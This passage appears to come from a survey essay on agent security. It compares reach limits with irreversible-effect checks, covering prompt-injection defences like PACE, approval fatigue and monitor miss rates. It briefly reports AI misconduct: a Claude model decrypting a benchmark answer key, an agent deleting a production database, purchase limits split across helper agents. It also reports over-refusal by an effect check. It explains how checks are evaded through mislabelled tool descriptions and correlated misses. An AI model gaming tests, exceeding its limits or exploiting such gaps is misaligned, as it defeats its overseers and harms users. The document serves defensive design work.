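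To find out which parts matter, Li and colleagues ran 1,167 cases with every combination of the path check, the effect check and a third part called boundary adaptation, which is meant to prevent needless refusals. Each case ran under all eight combinations, so differences don't come from some combinations getting easier cases. These are the results on two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn:

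| Parts in use | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed | AgentDyn attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4% | 76.8% | 25.0% | 66.7% |
| Path check | 0.0% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Effect check | 0.0% | 64.6% | 1.7% | 36.7% |
| Effect check and boundary adaptation | 0.0% | 66.2% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| All three | 0.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 33.3% |

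The path check alone stops attacks mostly by blocking the agent's work. On AgentDyn, it made cuts in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls, about 88%. The effect check stops nearly as many attacks and leaves the agent able to do much more. On a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, however, the effect check alone led to refusals in 99.3% of cases. Adding boundary adaptation reduced this to 1.6%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the full combination showed no security benefit beyond those of a smaller one.

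The number of completed AgentDyn tasks fell by half in these cases, which is hard to reconcile with a loss of under three points on the full benchmarks. Li and colleagues say that the selected cases have a different mix of tasks, but a company whose work resembled those cases would lose far more completed tasks than the full-benchmark figure suggests. The paired study also used only one model, Qwen-3.8-27B. In a separate test, a search for new attacks succeeded in 21 of 30 cases without a defence and in none with PACE, though with so few cases the true success rate with PACE could be as high as 11%.

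PACE can check only the effects that a tool's description mentions. If the description of a calendar's delete tool omits the emails to guests, PACE checks whether the user asked for the deletion but doesn't check the emails. It sensibly refuses calls to tools that have no description, but it can't recognize an incomplete one. The reversibility labels matter even more, because the tested configuration can release a call despite a failed authorization or budget check if the description marks its effects as reversible, with no recipient and nothing lasting. One wrong label could let a harmful call through even though it failed a check. PACE also tracks arguments, and it can recognize some encoded copies of a secret but not a paraphrase or a translation.

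### What 93% and 83% measure

When its rules don't determine whether to allow an action, a harness can ask a person. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code approved about 93% of permission prompts, and says that people pay less attention to each prompt as they see more of them. This approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the product's launch.

The 93% approval rate doesn't measure how many bad actions users let through. If 2% of the requests were bad, users who refused 7% might have caught all of them or none. Most requests from a coding agent are presumably fine, so even a perfectly attentive user would approve most of them. To measure attention, someone would have to insert requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they approve.

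Claude Code's auto mode approves safer actions without asking the user. Anthropic reports that it catches about 83% of "overeager" behavior, in which the agent goes further than it should, before the action happens. This figure is a share of unwanted actions, so it isn't comparable to a percentage of all prompts, and it doesn't measure how often auto mode blocks harmless actions.

A reviewer that misses 17% of unwanted actions is much better than none, but the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of unwanted actions. If each catch were independent, the chance of stopping all of *n* unwanted actions would be 0.83ⁿ, which is about 47% for four actions and 16% for ten. The catches probably aren't independent, since an action that gets past the reviewer once is likely to get past it again. The reviewer also offers little protection when an attacker has deceived the user, as in Anthropic's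 exercise with the cloud credentials.

Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new ones, but also interrupt the agent more often while it works. This is a reasonable way to supervise file edits, which take time and are easy to reverse, but not payments, which go through before anybody can interrupt them.

### Which actions deserve a prompt

Asking is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the interruption:

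*p* · *q* · *L* > *c*

A confirmation prompt is worth showing when its expected benefit exceeds the cost of asking. That benefit is the chance that the action is wrong, multiplied by the chance that the person notices and by the loss if the action goes ahead. With made-up numbers, a 1% chance of a $5,000 mistake and an 80% chance of noticing it make the prompt worth $40. If a hundred trivial prompts a day reduce the chance of noticing to 10%, the same prompt is worth $5. Trivial prompts therefore take up the person's time and also make the important prompt less effective.

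*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that separates what a model proposes from what the host program authorizes. It lists confirmation among the controls for commands that delete, overwrite, send, publish or otherwise commit a change. That list is too broad for a coding agent, which overwrites files so often that confirming each change would bring back approval fatigue. If the agent works on a copy-on-write layer, the harness can let it overwrite files freely and require confirmation once, when the developer merges the changes.

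A prompt is most useful for an action that nobody can easily undo, that the task may really require, and that the person can judge from what the prompt shows. Few actions in ordinary coding qualify:

| Action | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|
| Edit a file in a separate layer | Allow, and review all the changes at the end |
| Post to Slack for the fourth time in ten minutes | Refuse under a rule |
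| Read the cloud key during the time-out task | Refuse, with no option to approve |
| Publish the finished package | Ask, showing the changes and the destination |
| Pay a new supplier $4,000 | Ask, showing the payee and where the account number came from |

The cloud key gets no prompt because the task never needs it, and a developer who is tired or deceived might say yes.

The wording of the approval request also matters. Anthropic gives the command `find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;` as one that an office worker shouldn't have to judge. Most people can answer the question "Permanently delete 214 temporary files from the Reports folder?" provided that the harness works out the number and the folder itself instead of repeating the model's description. The approval should apply only to that exact call, frozen as in PACE, so that the agent can't ask about one recipient and email another.

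Approval prompts work worst when nobody is there to answer them. AWS describes assistants that may have to wait until the next morning for an approval. The harness can hold the agent's payments and messages in a queue for approval while the agent continues with other work. A person can review three queued actions properly, but would probably review forty no more carefully than forty separate prompts.

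## Should access be judged by reach or by irreversible effects?

A system can limit an agent by what it can reach or by what its actions do. A sandbox that hides the cloud key does the first, and a harness that lets the agent edit files overnight but holds its payments until morning does the second. Most real systems do some of both, but a team with limited time has to decide which to rely on, and the two approaches often lead to different decisions about the same action.

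The comparison is easier with each approach written as a complete rule:

- **Reach:** before the agent starts, somebody lists the resources its task needs. The agent may do anything with those resources and can't touch any others.
- **Irreversible effects:** the agent may use anything its user can. The harness stops it only before an action that nobody could undo in time, and then asks a person.

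Few people would use either rule in so pure a form, but the pure forms make it easier to find where each argument fails.

### The case for limiting reach

The argument has three premises:

1. Nobody can predict which actions an agent will choose.
2. People can check an agent's reach before it starts.
3. An agent can't do more harm than its reach allows.

Anthropic makes the fullest case for this view. It splits the risk of a deployment into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic therefore recommends setting a hard boundary around the agent before steering the model's behavior. Silverlock reaches a similar conclusion. He observes that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, and proposes giving the agent fewer rights, "so there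 is less to judge in the first place."

There is good evidence that agents are unpredictable. Anthropic reports, for example, that a Claude model, without being asked, worked out which benchmark it was taking in order to decrypt the answer key.

The other two premises are harder to defend together, because each works best with a different meaning of "reach". If reach means the files and hosts listed in a sandbox's settings, a short script can check it, but it doesn't bound the harm. In the Cowork case, the agent contacted only an approved host, but that host stored a user's files in a stranger's account. A broader definition, which includes everything that services will do for the agent, does bound the harm, but nobody can check it completely because hosted services can change at any time. The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that uses no outside services, or only a few that each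 do one narrow thing.

A bound can also be too high to be useful. Let *H*(*R*) be the worst harm that any sequence of actions could do within reach *R*. Removing resources can't make the worst case worse:

if *R* ⊆ *R′*, then *H*(*R*) ≤ *H*(*R′*)

But *H*(*R*) may still be enormous. An agent that can reach only one production database can still destroy it.

Limits on individual agents don't always limit the task as a whole. In an example from *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a task allows one purchase, but the agent passes it to two helpers and each buys one item.

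Some dangerous combinations of capabilities can be handled simply by limiting an agent's reach. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker generally needs all three to steal data through an agent, so a team can forbid any agent from having all three at once.

### Useful work and broad reach

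The main practical objection is that agents need broad access to be useful. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access had since become routine, and Anthropic said it made its developers more productive. The Frontier Model Forum similarly doubts that granting and removing permissions for every task suits recurring jobs, such as updating a calendar each day from an inbox.

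Zhou and Zhang offer a partial reply, which is that the access a task needs depends on the plan. Suppose an agent has to write a report from company records. It can process the approved records locally, or it can collect a larger set and send them to a hosted analysis service. Every permission in the hosted plan may be essential to that plan, although the task doesn't need it. If *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires and *G* is the set already granted, the agent should look for an adequate plan with

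*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

before it asks for more. This will help with many reports. It probably won't help much with finding out why a production service has failed, since the cause could be almost anywhere.

### The case for judging effects

People who favour judging effects argue that controls should prevent harm, and that access is only a rough guide to it. The same database login lets an agent do something harmless, such as counting customer records, or something disastrous, such as deleting them. If somebody can easily undo a mistake, preventing it may take more effort than repairing it. They therefore want controls to concentrate on the few actions that nobody can undo.

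Tian Pan, a practitioner, argues for this view in *Blast Radius Is the Permission Model*, a July 2026 post on tianpan.co. He says that roles and policies determine whether an identity may touch a resource, while the useful question about an agent is "what is the worst thing this task can do?" His example is the Replit deletion, in which the agent's credentials authorized every destructive command. But the controls he recommends include short-lived credentials, disposable workspaces and network allowlists, all of which limit reach. He also praises GitHub's coding agent because it can push only to branches beginning with `copilot/`. His post therefore supports the effects view more as a way to set priorities than as a way to enforce them.

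Patil and colleagues' undo runtime, *GoEX* (2024), comes closer to judging access purely by irreversible effects. If a mail service can't restore deleted messages, the runtime can save a copy before deleting one. *Parallax* (2026) describes a similar design that saves enough state before any destructive action to roll it back, but notes that this can't guarantee that effects outside the local system can be reversed.

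Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, suggest a policy based on this idea. Under it, an agent should act freely when an action has no outside effect, and should act and then notify somebody when it can restore the earlier state. Actions that need compensation require a person's approval or a budget agreed in advance. The agent must ask every time before an action that is hard to recover from, and must never take an irreversible one on its own. Waghmare and Sufi present this policy as an addition to limits on access, not a replacement.

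Judging access by irreversible effects is attractive if irreversible actions are rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a request that leads to 300 calls would involve two or three irreversible ones. The figure may not apply to agents with more freedom, because 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have some safeguard. In addition, nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to reverse.

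Waghmare and Sufi got a very different number when they applied their own approval rules to records of 1,209 ordinary benchmark runs. The rules would have paused 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or about 22%. The two results don't conflict, because these rules also covered repairable actions and the benchmarks include a lot of customer service. The number of interruptions seems to depend heavily on the kind of work and on where a team sets the threshold.

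### Where judging by effects fails

Reading a file doesn't change it, so a rule that restricts only changes would let an agent read everything. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) discusses an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Requiring approval for each reply limits what the agent sends, but it doesn't undo the sensitive read or block other ways the data could leave.

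Waghmare and Sufi's software tries to deal with this by treating any call that could send data out as irreversible once an agent has read data, unless somebody has approved the destination. In 29 recorded attacks, this rule would have paused the harmful action every time, while a rule that separated only reads from writes would have paused it in 18. All 11 extra cases depended on treating the retrieval of a web page as a possible leak. The researchers left out another 18 successful attacks because they couldn't link them to a particular action. More importantly for this dispute, the rule works by tracking which destinations the agent can contact, which is a question of reach.

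Misclassified actions are a more general problem. Waghmare and Sufi compared their draft list of tool classes with classes derived from the tools' own descriptions. The two differed for 118 of 481 tools, and 20 tools that needed approval under the list would have run without approval under the description-based classes. A reviewer agreed with the list on only 75 of 148 tools. He was a co-author who mostly approved an AI system's suggestions, and the list itself may be wrong, so these numbers measure disagreement rather than error.

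Their experiments are more convincing. In one, they closed a browser tab containing unsaved text and then reopened it. Chromium and Firefox restored the text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't, and none of the three restored it in a rich text editor. No single label for "close tab" is right in all these cases. A label can also go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that if a tool starts forwarding data to another company, its effects change even though its name and arguments stay the same.

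The premise that reversible mistakes do little harm is weaker when they are discovered late, because undoing them can erase later work. In another of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a file, a second writer changed a different paragraph, and the harness then restored the saved original. This erased the second writer's work every time. Another method, which compared the versions and merged them, kept that work when the edits were in separate paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out.

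Finally, harmless steps can add up to serious harm, as with the 600 changes to customer records. Anthropic's 0.8% figure doesn't count such sequences, because Claude labelled each call in isolation. A check that takes earlier actions into account can catch a harmful sequence, but only if somebody has written a rule for it. A limit on reach has an advantage here because it applies to every sequence, including those nobody anticipated.

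### Six actions under both rules

In this table, each agent's reach fits its job. "Ask" means that the harness stops the action until a person approves it.

| Action | The agent's job | Reach alone | Effects alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a cloud key | Fix the time-out option | Refuse | Allow |
| Delete a tracked file | Fix the time-out option | Refuse | Allow |
| Delete a database and its backups | Administer the database | Allow | Ask |
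| Send an email | Answer customers | Allow | Ask |
| Publish a package | Release new versions | Allow | Ask |
| Pay an invoice | Pay approved suppliers | Allow | Allow, if a refund is possible |

The effects rule allows an agent to read the cloud key because reading leaves the file unchanged, even though it can disclose the key. Counting disclosure as an effect would fix this, but only if the harness recognized the file as a secret. The reach rule works better here because it blocks access to the key whether or not the harness recognizes it as a secret.

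Git keeps every committed version of the tracked file `notes/packaging.md`, so the developer can restore it with one command. Refusing the deletion is harmless here because the task doesn't involve that file. But if the fix required removing an old file that nobody had listed, the reach rule would stop the agent to prevent a mistake that takes seconds to repair. The effects rule works better in that case, as long as the file has no uncommitted changes and the agent can't delete Git's history.

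An agent that administers a database may need to delete old tables and expired backups, so it has access to both the database and its backups. With that access, only a limit on irreversible effects stops it from deleting everything. The team could get the same protection by giving the backups a separate login that the agent doesn't have, but then somebody else has to manage them.

Nobody can recall a delivered email, so a rule based on irreversible effects requires a person to approve every routine reply, and that person will soon stop reading them. A rule based on reach lets every message through, including one that contains another customer's records. A sensible rule would depend on who receives the message and where its contents came from.

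Publishing a package is as hard to reverse as sending an email, but a team might publish once a week and send hundreds of emails a day. Because a bad release could affect thousands of users, it is reasonable to require approval before each one, as the effects rule does, when this interrupts the team only once a week.

A rule based on reach and a rule based on irreversible effects can both wrongly allow an ordinary payment. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The agent may be allowed to pay that supplier that amount, but the renewal commits the company to a contract that nobody asked the agent to sign. To catch this, a check has to consider whether the action fits the task, as well as what the agent can reach and whether the payment is likely to be refunded.

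### A limit on reach with checks at the exits

A combined design confines the agent to a small area, lets it work freely there, and checks effects only at the few points where something can leave. PORTICO's definition of an action already includes both its resource and its kind of effect. For an agent that fixes the time-out option and releases the new version, the combined design might work like this:

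1. The agent edits a copy of the project in a sandbox with no credentials and no general network access. The harness doesn't ask about anything the agent does to the copy.
2. Only three things can leave the sandbox: prompts to the model, changes to the real project, and a request to publish.
3. The developer reviews the changes before merging them.
4. A separate service holds the registry login. It uploads the package only if the tests passed on those exact files and the developer's approval is still valid.

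Such a design limits what OpenAI calls the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision. Here, apart from what the prompts disclose, that outcome is a bad change to a copy. OpenAI also advises placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits.

Google's version applies to a whole company. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes a "floor" of fixed rules with AI-based checks above it. The checks consider the context of each action and can require further proof, such as a touch on a security key or a manager's approval. If an attacker gets past the AI-based checks, the fixed rules still apply. The paper reports no measurements of how well the plan works.

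*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) builds a check into the step that makes a change permanent, requiring a complete, current approval for that exact change. In one test, agents fixed bugs but lost their permission to publish to production before they tried to use it. A service that checked only the state of the code still published all 12 fixes. One with the approval check published none, and in 11 cases the agents then published to a test environment that their instructions separately allowed.

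This protection covers only effects that pass through the protected service, but a limit on reach can close the other routes. The check at the exit controls what the agent does with a service it may contact, which a list of hosts can't do. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee still doesn't cover information the agent has already disclosed or any fact that the policy's author forgot to include.

Such a check can add little delay. Santos-Grueiro's added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Building the checks is likely to be a bigger burden. InfoQ (2026) notes that companies selling online services would have to let customers authorize individual actions, and that smaller security teams would struggle with false alarms and with judging intent. Another reason for caution is that most checks at exits will be custom software. In Anthropic's products, widely used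 virtual machine and container software held up, while the company's own custom proxy failed.

Silverlock's design enforces limits in both the harness and the network, so that a bug in one doesn't defeat the other. But the two layers could both fail at once, because they depend on the same task policy and the same record of what the agent has done. He therefore requires the system to block actions when the policy or the record fails. This protects against a crash, but not against a mistake in the policy, which both layers would enforce.

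### An expected-loss calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company's agents attempt 100 harmful actions a year, through mistakes or attacks, and each one that succeeds costs $10,000. A limit on reach misses 10% of them and costs $40,000 a year in set-up and blocked work. Effect checks on an agent with broad access miss 20% and cost $60,000 a year, mostly in delays. Using both leaves fewer exits to check, so the checks add only $10,000 to the $40,000.

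| Safeguard | Harmful actions that succeed | Loss from them | Cost of the safeguard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Reach limit | 10 | $100,000 | $40,000 | $140,000 |
| Effect checks | 20 | $200,000 | $60,000 | $260,000 |
| Both, failing independently | 2 | $20,000 | $50,000 | $70,000 |
| Both, failing together | 10 | $100,000 | $50,000 | $150,000 |

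In the last row, the effect checks stop none of the actions that get past the reach limit. The company still pays for the checks, so it would do slightly better with the reach limit alone.

Real systems probably fall somewhere between the last two rows. Let *q* be the share of actions past the reach limit that the effect checks also miss. The total is

$100,000 · *q* + $50,000

If the two layers fail independently, *q* = 0.2. Adding the checks saves money as long as *q* is below 0.9, so even fairly poor checks can be worth having. But *q* is likely to be higher than 0.2 even if the layers share no software, because an action that stays within a well-chosen reach tends to look legitimate, as the subscription renewal does. A deceived user can also defeat both layers by giving the agent access and then approving what it does.

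The reach limit beats the effect checks in this table because of the invented miss rates and costs. Different figures could reverse the order.

### What evidence could settle, and what it couldn't

Several parts of the dispute are empirical. Researchers could measure how often agents attempt harmful actions, how much access different jobs require, how often effect labels are wrong, and how long mistakes go unnoticed. They could also measure *q* by collecting the harmful actions that get past a reach limit and counting how many the effect checks stop. Most of this work hasn't been done. Waghmare and Sufi themselves call for live trials that measure completed tasks, approval requests and harm, since replaying old records can't show what an agent or a person would have done after a pause.

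Even with better measurements, companies could disagree about how much delay they should accept to avoid a rare disaster. Suppose a check costs $60,000 a year in delays and removes a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing $30 million. The expected saving is $30,000 a year, so a company that cares only about average cost would skip the check. A small company that couldn't survive the loss might reasonably pay for it, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

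People also disagree about what counts as a loss. If an agent reads a patient's records unnecessarily and nothing leaks, a hospital that tracks only damage would record no harm, but the patient may feel wronged. Someone who thinks the patient is right has a reason to limit an agent's reach whether or not its effects are irreversible.

The person who chooses the rule often doesn't bear the loss. A developer who skips the check before publishing a package saves a few minutes, but if the package is malicious, most of the damage falls on strangers who install it. Waghmare and Sufi count an action as compensable if the agent's principal accepts what the repair leaves behind, but the strangers never get to say whether they accept it.
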